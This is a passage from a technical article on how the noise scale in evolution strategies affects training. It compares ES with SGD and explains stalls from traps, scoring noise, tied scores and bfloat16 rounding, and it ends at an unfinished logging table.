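The side peaks vanish at σ ≈ 0.17, but up to σ ≈ 0.32 the curve still has stretches where the slope is weak. At σ = 0.2 and θ = 0.7, the slope is less than a quarter of what the hill alone would give. Above σ ≈ 0.32 the curve is concave, so the slope towards the top never weakens with distance from it.

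At σ = 0.2, the run moves towards 0 because copies on the outer side of the trap score lower than copies on the inner side. Fewer than one copy in a hundred lands close enough to 0 to score higher than the trap itself, and the escape does not depend on them.

For crests a distance w apart, the factor becomes exp(−2π²σ²/w²), so a taller ripple needs only a slightly larger σ. In *Using Stochastic Gradient Descent to Smooth Nonconvex Functions*, Sato and Iiduka (2023) smooth Rastrigin's function, x² − 10 cos(2πx) + 10, a standard test for optimisers. Its ripple is 25 times as tall, relative to its bowl, as the one above, yet the traps disappear at σ ≈ 0.44. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 smoothed the function well. Heavy-tailed noise did not, probably because a few very large samples dominated the average.

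### Gaps, cliffs and narrow peaks

A flat gap is harder, because it has no slope at all. Suppose that the score is 1 to the left of θ = 0, 0 between 0 and 1, and 2 to the right of 1. A run stands at the edge, θ = 0. With φ for the bell curve's density, the slope of the smoothed objective is

(1/σ) [2φ((1 − θ)/σ) − φ(θ/σ)],

which is positive when θ > ½ − σ² ln 2. At the edge this requires σ > 0.85, nearly the full width of the gap. With σ = 0.3, half the copies fall into the gap and about one in 2,300 reaches the far side, so the run backs away from the edge. With σ = 1, 16% of the copies land beyond the gap and the run crosses. A bigger prize shortens the necessary reach: if the far side is worth 10, σ = 0.47 is enough. If the far side is worth nothing, the slope is negative for every σ and the run stays on the ledge.

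The gap also shows how σ limits the detail ES can follow. For a right-or-wrong score like accuracy, *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives an upper bound of 2/σ² on how much the slope of F_σ can change per unit of distance, however abruptly the score itself jumps.

This blurring is a disadvantage when a narrow peak stands beside a lower, broad hill. For example, an objective might have a Gaussian peak of height 2 and width (standard deviation) 0.1 at θ = 0, and a Gaussian hill of height 1 and width 1 at θ = 3. Smoothing with perturbation scale σ reduces a peak of width s to s/√(s² + σ²) of its original height.

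| σ | Narrow peak after smoothing | Broad hill after smoothing | End of a run that starts on the narrow peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 1.00 | narrow peak |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.89 | narrow peak |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.71 | broad hill |

At σ = 0.5 the broad hill is higher than the narrow peak after smoothing, but the peak is still a local maximum, so the run stays there. At σ = 1 the run leaves weights that score 2 and settles on weights that score 1. This is a worse result if the goal is the single best network, but the broad hill may be better if the weights will later be rounded or otherwise disturbed.

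### What changes with millions of weights

With d weights, the noise moves each copy a distance of about σ√d. This distance hardly varies between copies. Dailey and colleagues give its standard deviation as σ/√2 for any d. For a model with seven billion weights and σ = 0.001, every copy lies about 84 units from the current weights, with a standard deviation of about 0.0007. Along any single direction chosen in advance, however, a copy moves only about 0.001.

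A barrier around a trap usually has to be crossed in a particular direction, so its width should be compared with σ, not with σ√d, the typical distance between the perturbed weights and the current ones. For example, if each of a million weights has its own copy of the ripple above and the score is the sum, then at σ = 0.01 the perturbed weights lie about 10 units from the current ones, ten times the distance between crests. But each individual weight moves by only about 0.01, so averaging over the perturbations leaves each ripple at 99.8% of its original height. The traps disappear at σ ≈ 0.17, as they do with one weight.

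The radius matters for a peak that is narrow in many directions at once, because the losses multiply. A peak of width 1 in one direction keeps 99.5% of its height at σ = 0.1. If it has width 1 in each of 1,000 directions, it keeps 0.7%. For small σ, a Taylor expansion gives the general rule:

F_σ(θ) ≈ F(θ) + (σ²/2) tr ∇²F(θ).

The trace sums the curvature of the score over all the weights. It is negative near a peak and more negative near a sharp one, so smoothing lowers the score more where total sharpness is greater.

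Sarkar and colleagues work out when this penalty matters as d grows. If σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, the expected ES update converges to the plain gradient, and ES is no better than gradient ascent at getting past a barrier. If σ is proportional to 1/√d, the update keeps a contribution from the changing curvature. If σ shrinks more slowly, that contribution can grow without limit for some smooth functions. With seven billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.000012, so σ = 0.001 is about 84 times larger. The theorem assumes that the lengths of the weight vector and the gradient stay fixed as d grows, and it doesn't specify the constants, so 1/√d is only a rough guide for a particular network.

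### Five test landscapes and a simulated humanoid

The best-known experiments on this subject compare ES with finite differences, which estimate the gradient from tiny changes to each weight. In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018) ran both on five landscapes with two weights each. The finite-difference method used changes of 10⁻⁷, so it followed the ordinary gradient.

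| Landscape | ES with large σ | ES with smaller σ | Finite differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut: high scores around a hole that scores zero | σ = 0.16: centres itself in the hole | 0.04: keeps its copies clear of the hole; 0.002: sits at the rim | sits at the rim |
| Narrowing path: the score rises along a ridge that gets thinner | σ = 0.12: stops early | 0.04 and 0.0005: gets further | reaches the end |
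| Fleeting peaks: small peaks on the way to the best area | σ = 0.16: passes them all | 0.048: hops along and sticks on the last; 0.002: sticks on the first | sticks on the first |
| Gradient gap: a zero-score gap with higher ground beyond | σ = 0.18: crosses | does not cross | does not cross |
| Gradient cliff: the same edge with nothing beyond | σ = 0.18: stays on high ground | stays on high ground | stays on high ground |

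The donut landscape is the most extreme case. With σ = 0.16, most perturbed copies land on the high-scoring ring while the central weights score zero. This maximizes F_σ, but the central weights are useless on their own.

Lehman and colleagues also gave the finite-difference method momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. With a momentum of about 0.8 or more, the method crossed the gap but also ran off the cliff. ES with σ = 0.18 crossed the gap but did not run off the cliff, because some of its perturbed copies had already been evaluated on the far side.

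The larger experiment used Humanoid, a simulated robot that learns to walk, with a network of about 167,000 weights. Lehman and colleagues trained networks to a score of about 6,000, ten with each of three methods: ES with σ = 0.02, a genetic algorithm with mutations of σ = 0.00224, and TRPO, the policy-gradient method from the earlier comparisons. They then made 1,000 copies of each network, added noise with σ = 0.02 to each copy's weights, scored each copy over 100 trials, and divided the median score by the original network's score.

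The ES networks kept significantly more of their score than the others, even when the genetic algorithm's networks received only the weaker noise used in their own training. The genetic algorithm could not train with larger mutations because too few offspring were as good as their parents. Weights that tolerate σ = 0.02 are therefore uncommon in this problem, and ES found them because its objective rewards them.

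The test measures tolerance to the same noise that ES trained with, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for a benefit. Lehman and colleagues leave open whether such networks also cope better with other disturbances, such as a changed environment. TRPO needed less simulation to reach the same score. It never perturbs the weights, yet it produced more tolerant networks than the genetic algorithm did, which suggests that gradient steps also favour tolerant weights somewhat.

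### How SGD leaves a poor region

Each SGD step contains a random error ω, the difference between the mini-batch gradient and the true one. Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018), in *An Alternative View*, show that this error smooths the loss much as ES noise smooths the score. Let y = θ − α∇L(θ) be the point that an exact gradient step would reach. The actual step goes to y − αω, and the next exact step starts from there. Averaged over the error, the sequence of points y therefore follows

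y ← y − α∇E[L(y − αω)],

which is gradient descent on the loss blurred by αω. Sato and Iiduka calculate the amount of blur. If the gradient error of a single training example has a typical size τ, a batch of b examples blurs the loss over a distance of about ατ/√b. A batch four times as large halves the blur, and so does halving the learning rate.

Kleinberg and colleagues ran SGD on a spiky one-dimensional function from 100 random starting points. Without noise, the runs got stuck on many different spikes, and with too much noise they wandered at random. A medium amount of noise brought all of them to within about 1.5 of the optimum, and restarting them with less noise then brought them closer. Practitioners do something similar when they start with a large learning rate and reduce it later.

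Under their theorem, SGD gets close to a target and stays there with probability at least one half if the blurred loss slopes towards the target from everywhere in the region. They checked this condition for two image classifiers, a ResNet and a DenseNet, by measuring gradients at random points within 0.5 of the training path. All of these gradients pointed broadly towards the final weights. Because the run had determined those final weights, they also trained small versions from a shared start with 50 random seeds and compared every path with every endpoint. For the ResNet, 2 of 343,000 gradients pointed the wrong way. A third architecture, VGG, did not show the pattern, so the condition does not hold for all networks.

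Unlike ES's blur, SGD's depends on the network's current weights. The gradient error is larger where the loss is sharply curved, and it shrinks as the network fits its data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied the effects on MNIST. At many points during a run, they switched to full-batch gradient descent, which has no mini-batch noise and descends into the nearest valley. Early in training, different switching points led to different valleys, and later ones were flatter. After a certain time, the valleys were all much the same because SGD could no longer change valleys. Larger learning rates and smaller batches delayed this freezing and led to flatter final valleys, though test accuracy barely changed. An ES run with a fixed σ has no such freezing point, because its perturbed copies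 spread as widely at the end as at the start.

A large learning rate can also push SGD out of a minimum without any noise. Near a minimum with curvature λ, each gradient step multiplies the distance to the minimum by |1 − αλ|. If α exceeds 2/λ, the distance grows, so the weights cannot settle there.

Whether a large learning rate drives gradient descent out of a minimum depends on the minimum's curvature, not on how good the minimum is. In the ripple example, with −F as the loss, the curvature is 6.7 at the trap and 8.9 at the best point. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle in the trap if α is above 0.30, or at the best point if α is above 0.22. Any learning rate large enough to force it out of the trap is also too large for it to settle at the best point, whereas ES with σ = 0.2 moves directly to the best point.

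Two recent analyses connect the learning rate with the noise. According to Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, the average path of many SGD runs descends

L(θ) + ½ tr(C∇²L(θ)),

where C describes how far the runs have spread around their average. With C = σ²I this is the ES penalty from the expansion above, with the sign changed for a loss. The difference is that the user of ES sets the spread directly, while in SGD it results from the learning rate, the batch size and the loss surface itself. The equations predicted the measured learning curves of small networks better than the usual noise-free approximation, but failed where the runs split into strongly uneven groups. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that mini-batch noise makes SGD settle at curvatures below 2/α, and that smaller batches push it towards flatter solutions.

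None of this helps where the gradient of every training example is zero, because the mini-batch error is then also zero and plain SGD stops. Nonzero gradients do not guarantee an escape either. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) constructs landscapes in which SGD escapes arbitrarily slowly at every setting. For an ordinary differentiable loss, though, SGD already provides a form of smoothing with almost no extra computation.

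### Small mutations amount to noisy gradient descent

At the other extreme, as σ shrinks, even methods that never average their copies behave like gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, prove this for a very simple form of neuroevolution (evolutionary training of a network). It uses one network and no population:

1. Add Gaussian noise σε to all the weights.
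2. If the loss does not rise, keep the new weights.
3. If it rises by ΔL, keep them with probability exp(−βΔL), and otherwise restore the old ones. The constant β sets how strict the rule is.

For a small mutation, ΔL is about σε·∇L. The rule accepts every downhill mutation and rejects a fraction βΔL of the uphill ones, so the average move per step is −(βσ²/2)∇L. This is gradient descent with learning rate βσ²/2, plus random noise of variance σ² in each weight. If the rule rejects every uphill mutation, the average move still points straight down the gradient, but its length is σ/√(2π) regardless of the steepness.

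Whitelam and colleagues confirmed the match with gradient descent by averaging 1,000 runs on a network of 90 weights and 100 runs on a deep network of 7,489 weights. Single runs scattered around the gradient descent path, and when the rule accepted some uphill moves, they looked little like it. The match broke down as σ grew. With larger mutations the network could still learn, but along a different path, and with very large ones it did not learn in any practical time.

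Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, obtain a similar limit for methods that try many mutations and keep the best. As the steps shrink and the number of mutations grows without bound, the chosen mutation converges to the SGD step. Their proof excludes the ES of Salimans and colleagues because that method combines the scores of its copies, but the matching learning curves of Zhang and colleagues at σ = 0.002 suggest that it also behaves like SGD when σ is small. A small σ therefore leaves ES stuck in most of the traps that would hold gradient descent. It can also stop a run where there is no trap, as the next section explains.

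### What too much noise costs

A large σ moves the optimum of the smoothed objective away from the optimum of the score. Suppose the score rises in a straight line, F(θ) = θ, up to θ = 1 and is 0 beyond it. The best weight is 1, but half of the perturbed copies around that point would score 0, so ES stops short of it, at 0.97 with σ = 0.01, 0.83 with σ = 0.1 and 0.71 with σ = 0.3.

Reducing σ late in the run recovers much of this loss, just as a falling learning rate does for SGD. In the ripple example, a run could leave the trap at σ = 0.2 and then continue at 0.05. However, reducing σ does not return a run to a better region it has already left, so a run that has moved from the narrow peak to the broad hill stays there.

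Increasing σ also lowers the copies' scores, and eventually every copy scores worse than the current weights. Dailey and colleagues measured this in their Sudoku runs by perturbing saved versions of the model 300 times at each of several noise levels. For the untrained starting model, more noise spread the scores out but hardly changed their mean. After 100 updates, more noise clearly lowered the mean. After 500 updates, copies at σ = 0.001, the value used in training, scored several standard deviations below the current model.

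A simple calculation explains why the model kept improving all the same. Let the score fall away with the same curvature q in all d directions, and let g be its gradient. A copy then scores

F(θ + σε) ≈ F(θ) + σg·ε − ½qσ²‖ε‖².

The last term is the penalty for distance, which averages ½qσ²d. All the copies lie at almost the same distance, so the penalty varies between them by only √(2/d) of its average, or 0.14% for a million weights. Subtracting the mean score removes nearly all of the penalty and leaves the differences that come from the slope.

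Curvature makes the average perturbed copy worse than the current model. This penalty exceeds the slope's typical effect once the perturbation scale σ exceeds 2‖g‖/(qd), where g is the gradient, q is the curvature and d is the number of weights. The penalty also varies between copies, but this variation hides the slope only when σ exceeds about √2‖g‖/(q√d), which is about 700 times larger for a million weights. Between these two values of σ, nearly all the copies can be worse than the current model and still indicate the right direction. The range is narrower for real networks, because they curve sharply in far fewer than d directions and the number of curved directions takes the place of d.

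ES fails when σ is beyond this range. When Dailey and colleagues scored the same noise directions at different scales, the scores usually still correlated, but less so as the scales moved apart. After 300 updates on Sudoku, runs with too large a σ had learned less than runs with a medium one. If every perturbed copy scores worse than the current weights, that alone is no reason to lower σ. If the copies also all score the same, far below the unperturbed model, σ should be lowered because the noise has broken every copy.

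## Why very low noise can stall a run

When the noise scale σ is too small, a run often looks healthy even though its score has stopped improving. Many of the perturbed copies score at least as well as the current weights, and the run keeps producing updates. Five mechanisms can cause this kind of stall. Raising σ usually helps, but it can't fix updates that are lost to rounding, and improving the scoring is sometimes a better remedy.

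### ES stops where SGD would

The first cause is the trap described in the previous section. With a small σ, ES follows the plain gradient and stops at the same local optima as gradient descent. In the ripple example, this happens for any σ below about 0.17. The smoothed slope in the trap is zero, so neither a larger population nor a different learning rate gets the run out.

A small σ can work well on some problems. Zhang and colleagues found in preliminary tests that σ = 0.002 worked best on MNIST, where the score has no random noise and gradient descent doesn't get stuck.

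In a trap, the estimated gradient is close to zero even when the population is large enough to estimate it accurately. The test is to restart from the same checkpoint with σ two or three times larger and, if the score has a gradient, to try a few steps of gradient ascent as well. If gradient ascent also stalls but the run with the larger σ makes progress again, the cause is a trap, and the remedy is to train with the larger σ for a while and reduce it later. For a network with millions of weights, the gradient estimate is rarely accurate enough to show that the slope is zero, so it makes sense to rule out the other four causes first.

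### The score difference sinks below the scoring noise

Scores are rarely exact. A game has random events, a language model may sample its answers at random, and different copies may get different questions. Suppose that each observed score contains a random error ξ with standard deviation s. For an antithetic pair, the difference between the two observed scores is

D = F(θ + σε) − F(θ − σε) + ξ₊ − ξ₋ ≈ 2σ(g·ε) + (ξ₊ − ξ₋),

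where g is the gradient of the score. The product g·ε has a standard deviation of ‖g‖, so the slope contributes 2σ‖g‖ to the typical size of D. The two errors contribute √2·s, and

signal / noise = 2σ‖g‖ / (√2·s) = √2·σ‖g‖ / s.

This ratio shrinks in proportion to σ. To turn D into a gradient estimate, ES divides it by 2σ, which restores the signal but magnifies the errors. For each weight, a single pair adds an error of variance 2s²/(2σ)² = s²/(2σ²). Halving σ quadruples this variance, and cutting σ to a tenth multiplies it by 100. Averaging divides the variance by the number of pairs, so a run with a tenth of the noise needs 100 times as many copies, or 100 times as many questions per copy, to compensate.

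With z-scores, the damage doesn't show up as larger steps. Dailey and colleagues show that the length of a z-scored update is about α√(d/N) whatever the scores are. Scoring noise changes only how much of that movement goes uphill. On average, an update moves αu along the gradient, where

u = σ‖g‖ / √(σ²‖g‖² + s²)

is 1 for exact scores and 0 for pure noise. For example, let the score be accuracy on 200 questions, with a 50% chance of a right answer on each. Random sampling of the answers then gives s = √(0.25/200) ≈ 0.035. If the slope alone makes copies differ by about 0.02 at σ = 0.001, u is 0.49. At σ = 0.0001 the slope makes them differ by only 0.002, and u is 0.056. The run moves just as far per update, but only about a ninth as far uphill.

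Using the same random seed for both copies of a pair cancels some of the error. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, using a language model with 1.5 billion weights to answer grade-school maths questions from GSM8K. At σ = 0.001, the two copies' scores had a correlation of 0.13, and their difference had 1.99 times the variance of a single score. At σ = 0.0001, the correlation was 0.55 and the variance ratio 0.82. This tenfold cut in σ therefore reduced the error variance by a factor of about 2.4, while the variance that comes from the slope falls by a factor of 100. Close agreement between the copies at low σ is mostly evidence that they are nearly the same model. With independent seeds, subtracting the scores did not reduce the variance at any of the three noise levels tested.

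Removing the randomness from the answers doesn't make the score smooth. Dailey and colleagues had the model always choose its most probable next token and measured its accuracy on Sudoku puzzles at many points along a random line through the weights. Much of the variation in accuracy occurred over distances far shorter than the σ they trained with, because single answers flip between right and wrong. For ES this roughness acts like scoring noise, but scoring the same weights twice does not reveal it, since both scores are identical. A better check is to split the questions into two halves, score every copy on both, and correlate the two sets of scores across copies. A correlation near zero means the differences between copies depend mostly on which questions were used.

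The remedies are to give every copy the same questions and seeds, use more questions or copies, or raise σ. Doubling σ improves the signal-to-noise ratio as much as quadrupling the number of questions, and it has no downside until curvature distorts the gradient estimate.

### Tied scores and full-length random steps

When 200 questions are graded right or wrong, accuracy changes in steps of 0.005. A perturbation that makes the right answers slightly more likely, without changing any answer, has no effect on the score.

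Let m be the average number of questions that one copy of a pair answers correctly and the other does not. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* derives the chance that the two scores tie, which works out to about 1/√(2πm), with

m = 2Bp(1 − p)(1 − ρ).

B is the number of questions, p is the accuracy and ρ is the correlation between the two copies' right and wrong answers. As σ shrinks, the copies become nearly identical, so ρ approaches 1 and m approaches 0. The approximation is inaccurate when m is below about 1, so the table uses a direct calculation for 200 questions and 50% accuracy, treating the disagreements as independent.

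| Correlation ρ | Questions on which the copies disagree (m) | Chance of a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 47% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 91% |

In the last row, a run needs about 31 pairs per update to have a 95% chance that even one pair differs.

The same paper tested the formula without training. It used 200 antithetic pairs at σ = 0.001 on GSM8K, with three Qwen2.5 language models and batches of 4 to 32 questions. Between 12.5% and 49.5% of the pairs tied, and the formula's predictions were off by two percentage points on average. The largest model had the highest ρ, about 0.6, so the same σ changed fewer of its answers. The test needs only forward passes, so it can check a planned σ and batch size before a run with little compute.

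If every copy ties, the standard deviation of the scores is zero. Most programs add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, so the update is zero and the run freezes. A near-tie is worse. If 29 of 30 copies answer 100 questions correctly and one answers 101, that copy's z-score is √29 ≈ 5.4, and the others get −0.19 each. The update is then almost exactly the noise vector of a single copy (the cosine between them is 0.98), yet it is as long as an update based on large, reliable differences. With seven billion weights, α = 5 × 10⁻⁴ and N = 30, that length is about 7.6. If the extra right answer was luck, the step is random. After 500 such steps, the weights have drifted about 170 units from their starting point with no improvement.

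Raw scores don't have this problem, because the update shrinks along with the differences. The paper on population scaling compared raw and z-scored scores using only two antithetic pairs per update and 16 questions per batch. With two pairs, z-scoring turns a gap of any size into +1 and −1. Over 200 updates, the z-scored runs collapsed towards zero accuracy for all three models on both GSM8K and TREC, a question-classification task. The raw-score runs never collapsed, and all improved except the smallest model on GSM8K.

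Ba and colleagues found the opposite with a larger population, where z-scores gave higher rewards than unnormalised scores throughout training. The results are compatible because, with 30 or so copies, z-scoring preserves the relative sizes of the differences and the standard deviation is less erratic, so z-scoring does harm mainly when nearly all the copies tie.

A compromise is to divide by the larger of the measured standard deviation and a fixed floor. The paper on population scaling proposes this but does not test it. A sensible floor would be the spread that scoring noise alone produces. With a floor of 0.01, the update in the example above would shrink to 9% of its full length. The other remedies are a larger σ, more questions, or a score with finer steps. One such score is the log-probability that the model gives to the right answer, which almost never ties, but not every model or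 task provides it.

### Rounding erases the noise

Large language models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size, and near 0.02 it is 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012. When a program adds noise of 0.00001 to a weight of 0.02, the sum rounds back to 0.02. The noisy copy then differs from the current model only in its smallest weights, and the two usually get the same score. The table gives the share of weights that change when a program adds Gaussian noise and rounds to the nearest bfloat16 number.

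| σ | Weights near 0.02 | Weights near 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | practically none | none |
| 0.0001 | 54% | 1.5% |
| 0.00025 | 81% | 33% |
| 0.001 | 95% | 81% |

Rounding can also erase the update. In a z-scored update, a single weight typically changes by α/√N, which is 0.00009 for α = 5 × 10⁻⁴ and N = 30. If the program adds the update directly to the bfloat16 weights, rounding erases about half of the changes to weights near 0.02 and more than 99% of the changes to weights near 0.1. A larger σ doesn't help, because σ doesn't affect the length of a z-scored update.

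The best measurements of this loss come from gradient training, where the arithmetic is the same. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, studied models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In runs that stored the weights only in bfloat16, at least 79% of the updates to those weights disappeared at every check. Keeping a 32-bit master copy of the weights raised one model's success rate on simulated tasks from 89.0% to 97.7% at the default learning rate, and from 5.1% to 80.9% at a tenth of that rate. The training loss fell in all of these runs, so it was a poor indicator of the problem.

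A 32-bit master copy protects ES updates in the same way, but it may not protect the noise. Published bfloat16 weights start exactly on the grid of values the format allows. If each perturbed copy is rounded back to bfloat16 before scoring, small perturbations are lost until the updates have moved the master weights off the grid. Saving the trained model in bfloat16 rounds the weights again. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) finds that a change must reach about 0.2–0.4% of a weight's size to survive this rounding, so the saved file's score is the one that matters.

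Another remedy is stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average equals the unrounded value. Noise of 0.00001 on a weight of 0.02 then becomes a jump of 0.00012 about 8% of the time. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested stochastic rounding of the updates while fine-tuning a small language model with gradients. With it, the best learning rate for bfloat16 fell to the level of 32-bit training, which suggests that ordinary rounding had been suppressing small updates.

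The problem is most severe in quantised models, which store each weight as an integer of eight or even four bits to save memory. A four-bit weight has only 16 possible values, and an update smaller than half a step rounds to nothing. Xu, Miikkulainen and Qiu (2026), in *Quantized Evolution Strategies*, train such models with ES directly:

1. Round the noise σε stochastically to whole steps, so that small noise becomes an occasional full step instead of disappearing.
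2. Score the copies and compute the update αĝ as usual, using the rounded noise.
3. Add the remainder left over from earlier rounding: u = αĝ + γe, where e is the remainder and γ is a decay factor of at most 1.
4. Round u to whole steps and apply it to the weights. Save the difference between u and its rounded value as the new e.

Small updates in a consistent direction therefore add up until they reach half a step, but the decay limits how far they can build up. With γ = 0.9, a constant update of size a builds up to at most 10a, so constant updates smaller than 0.05 of a step never take effect. Storing e in 16 bits can take more memory than the quantised model itself, so the program rebuilds e for each update from the random seeds and scores of about the last 50 updates.

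Xu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into a target number. After 300 updates, a four-bit model with 3 billion weights solved 31.85% of the puzzles, compared with 2.8% before training and 14.25% with QuZO, an earlier zeroth-order method for quantised models. A four-bit model half that size solved 16.0%, compared with 3.5% before training and 5.25% with QuZO. QuZO also rounds stochastically, but the methods differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the saved remainder alone.

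*Fine-tuning Quantized Neural Networks with Zeroth-order Optimization* (2025) avoids the coarse grid by leaving the integers fixed and perturbing the continuous scale factors that convert them back into ordinary numbers. Sarkar and colleagues avoided ties when they used ES to repair an eight-bit language model of seven billion weights that at first could not solve any GSM8K problems. Their score measured how closely the model's next-token probabilities matched those of the original model, so it varied smoothly even when no answer changed.

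### Classical ES: σ is also the step

The older evolution strategies have no learning rate, so the noise scale σ sets the step size. A (1,10) strategy makes ten mutated copies of one parent, and the best copy becomes the next parent, so the step is too small if σ is too small.

The standard test problem is the sphere function, where the loss is the squared distance to the optimum. Let the parent be at distance R in d dimensions. In the direction of the optimum, each copy moves by σ times a standard normal number, and the best of ten moves by about 1.54σ on average. In the other directions the copy moves sideways, by a total squared distance of about σ²d. The new squared distance is therefore about (R − 1.54σ)² + σ²d, and the expected progress per generation, for large d, is

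φ = 1.54σ − σ²d/(2R).

The best σ is 1.54R/d, which gives progress φ = 1.54²R/(2d). At a tenth of that σ, the first term falls to a tenth and the second to a hundredth. In units of 1.54²R/d, progress is then 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.095, which is 19% of the maximum of 0.5. At twice the best σ, progress is zero, and beyond that the parent moves away from the optimum. The narrow band of σ that gives useful progress is called the evolution window.

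For example, with d = 100 and R = 10, the best σ is 0.154, which brings the parent 0.118 closer to the optimum per generation. With σ = 0.0154, nearly half of the copies improve on the parent, but only slightly, and the gain is 0.022. The window also moves, because the best σ shrinks as the parent approaches the optimum. At first, a run that keeps σ at 0.0154 covers a growing fraction of the remaining distance each generation, but it stalls at a distance of about 0.5, where the sideways movement cancels the gain.

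Classical strategies therefore adjust σ during the run. With one parent and one copy, a common rule is to raise σ when more than a fifth of the mutations succeed and lower it when fewer do. Other strategies let each copy inherit and mutate its own σ, or raise σ when successive steps point in similar directions.

None of this applies directly to the loop in the first section, where α sets the step length. With z-scores and no 1/σ factor, reducing σ does not change the step length. If the 1/σ factor is included, a tenfold smaller σ makes the steps ten times longer, and the run may collapse instead of stalling. A fair comparison of noise levels must account for these differences in step length.

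### Worse copies, better model

The most direct test of low noise in language models is the experiment by Dailey and colleagues. In its first part, described in the previous section, they perturbed saved versions of the model 300 times at each of nine noise levels from 0.0001 to 0.002. The saved versions came from training runs on Sudoku and Countdown that used σ = 0.001 and the same 800 problems for every update.

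For the saved models from later in training, only the smallest noise levels, 0.0001 and 0.00025, still gave some copies that beat the current model. At 0.001, practically every copy was worse. But when Dailey and colleagues compared these noise levels on Sudoku, the runs with σ = 0.0001 and 0.00025 made much less progress than the run with σ = 0.001, even though they had more copies that beat the current model. If ES worked by finding better copies, the low-noise runs should have trained the better model. In their wider sweep, performance dropped at both very small and very large σ.

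They explain the result with a model of the score that has a slope g, downward curvature Q (a matrix) and scoring noise s. As the previous section showed, the curvature penalty differs between copies. These differences have a variance of ½σ⁴tr(Q²), where tr(Q²) is the sum of the squared curvatures over all directions. They blur the comparison between copies just as scoring noise does. The share of the movement that goes uphill becomes

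u = ‖g‖ / √(‖g‖² + s²/σ² + ½σ²tr(Q²)).

The noise term falls as σ grows, and the curvature term rises. Their sum is smallest, and u is largest, at

σ* = (2s² / tr(Q²))^(1/4).

Because of the fourth root, σ* depends only weakly on the noise level. Scoring 16 times as many questions cuts s to a quarter but only halves σ*.

Moving uphill is not the only effect of an update, because the random part of the movement costs something on a curved surface. The expected change in the score is about

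αu‖g‖ − α²tr(Q)/(2N),

and the run stalls when the two terms are equal. The gain shrinks as the slope flattens during training, but the cost doesn't, so a run with a low u stalls earlier.

The table shows an example with the invented values s = 0.01, ‖g‖ = 10, tr(Q) = 10⁵ and tr(Q²) = 2 × 10⁸, for which the best σ is 0.001. The learning rate and population come from the Sudoku run. The share of better copies is calculated by assuming that scores are normally distributed.

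| σ | Copies that score above the current weights | Uphill share u | Expected gain per update, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 48% | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| 0.00025 | 38% | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 0.002 | practically none | 0.44 | 0.18 |

At σ = 0.0001, nearly half of the copies beat the current model, but mostly because of scoring noise, and the gain per update is a thirtieth of the best. The run stalls once the slope falls from 10 to about 9.1, whereas with σ = 0.001 it continues until the slope reaches about 3.5. A smaller learning rate doesn't solve the problem. With the best α for each σ, the gain is proportional to u², and the gains still differ by a factor of 34.

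In this model, copies are normally worse than their parent when σ is well chosen. At σ*, the average copy scores s√(r/2) below its parent, where r = tr(Q)²/tr(Q²) is roughly the number of strongly curved directions. In the example, r is 50 and the average copy is 5 percentage points worse. Dailey and colleagues also produced the effect outside language models, in a network of 60,000 weights trained on MNIST from random weights.

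The formula for σ* needs s and tr(Q²), and Dailey and colleagues leave it to future work to estimate them during a run. Their own equations suggest a way to do so from a saved checkpoint. The variance of the copies' scores is

V(σ) = s² + ‖g‖²σ² + ½tr(Q²)σ⁴,

so scoring a few hundred copies at each of several noise levels and fitting this curve gives all three unknowns. With 300 copies, each measured variance has a standard error of about 8%. There is also a quick check. At σ*, the noise and curvature terms are equal, so V is at least 2s². If the copies' scores have a standard deviation below about 1.4 times s, σ is below its best value.

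### Lost signal or a trapped search

Ba and colleagues also warn against a low σ, but for a different reason. They write that a narrow search may overfit the observed rewards and get trapped around a local optimum. They offer this as advice on choosing σ and don't compare training runs to support it. They trained at σ = 0.0015, somewhat above the value that worked for Dailey and colleagues.

The two papers agree on the advice, but the Sudoku runs fit Dailey and colleagues' explanation better. At a local optimum, few nearby copies should beat the current model, yet the low-noise runs had more copies that did so than the run that learned well. Ordinary overfitting should raise the score on the training problems more than the score on new ones, but the low-noise runs fell behind even on the training problems.

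These explanations overlap. An update that follows one copy's lucky answers overfits the observed rewards only for a single step, which is the same thing as scoring noise. Jagged detail in the accuracy curve also acts as noise when it is much finer than σ, but it can trap a run when it is wider than σ. A run with a very small σ could therefore get stuck on a bump that a larger σ would average away.

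Neither paper reports the experiment that would separate the two causes, which is to continue a stalled low-noise checkpoint with the same σ but many more copies or questions. If the run starts improving again, the signal had been lost in noise. If it stays stalled but improves with a larger σ, it was in a trap. Switching from SGD to ES with a small σ can also make a trained model worse, as the section on starting from trained weights describes.

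### What to log

The most useful things to record are the raw score of every copy, before normalisation, and the score of the current weights, which takes one extra evaluation per update. The length of each update and the total drift are easy to add. Rounding is the best thing to check first, because it can also explain the ties, and the check only requires counting the changed weights in one copy, with no scoring.

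| What to log | Pattern | Likely meaning | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
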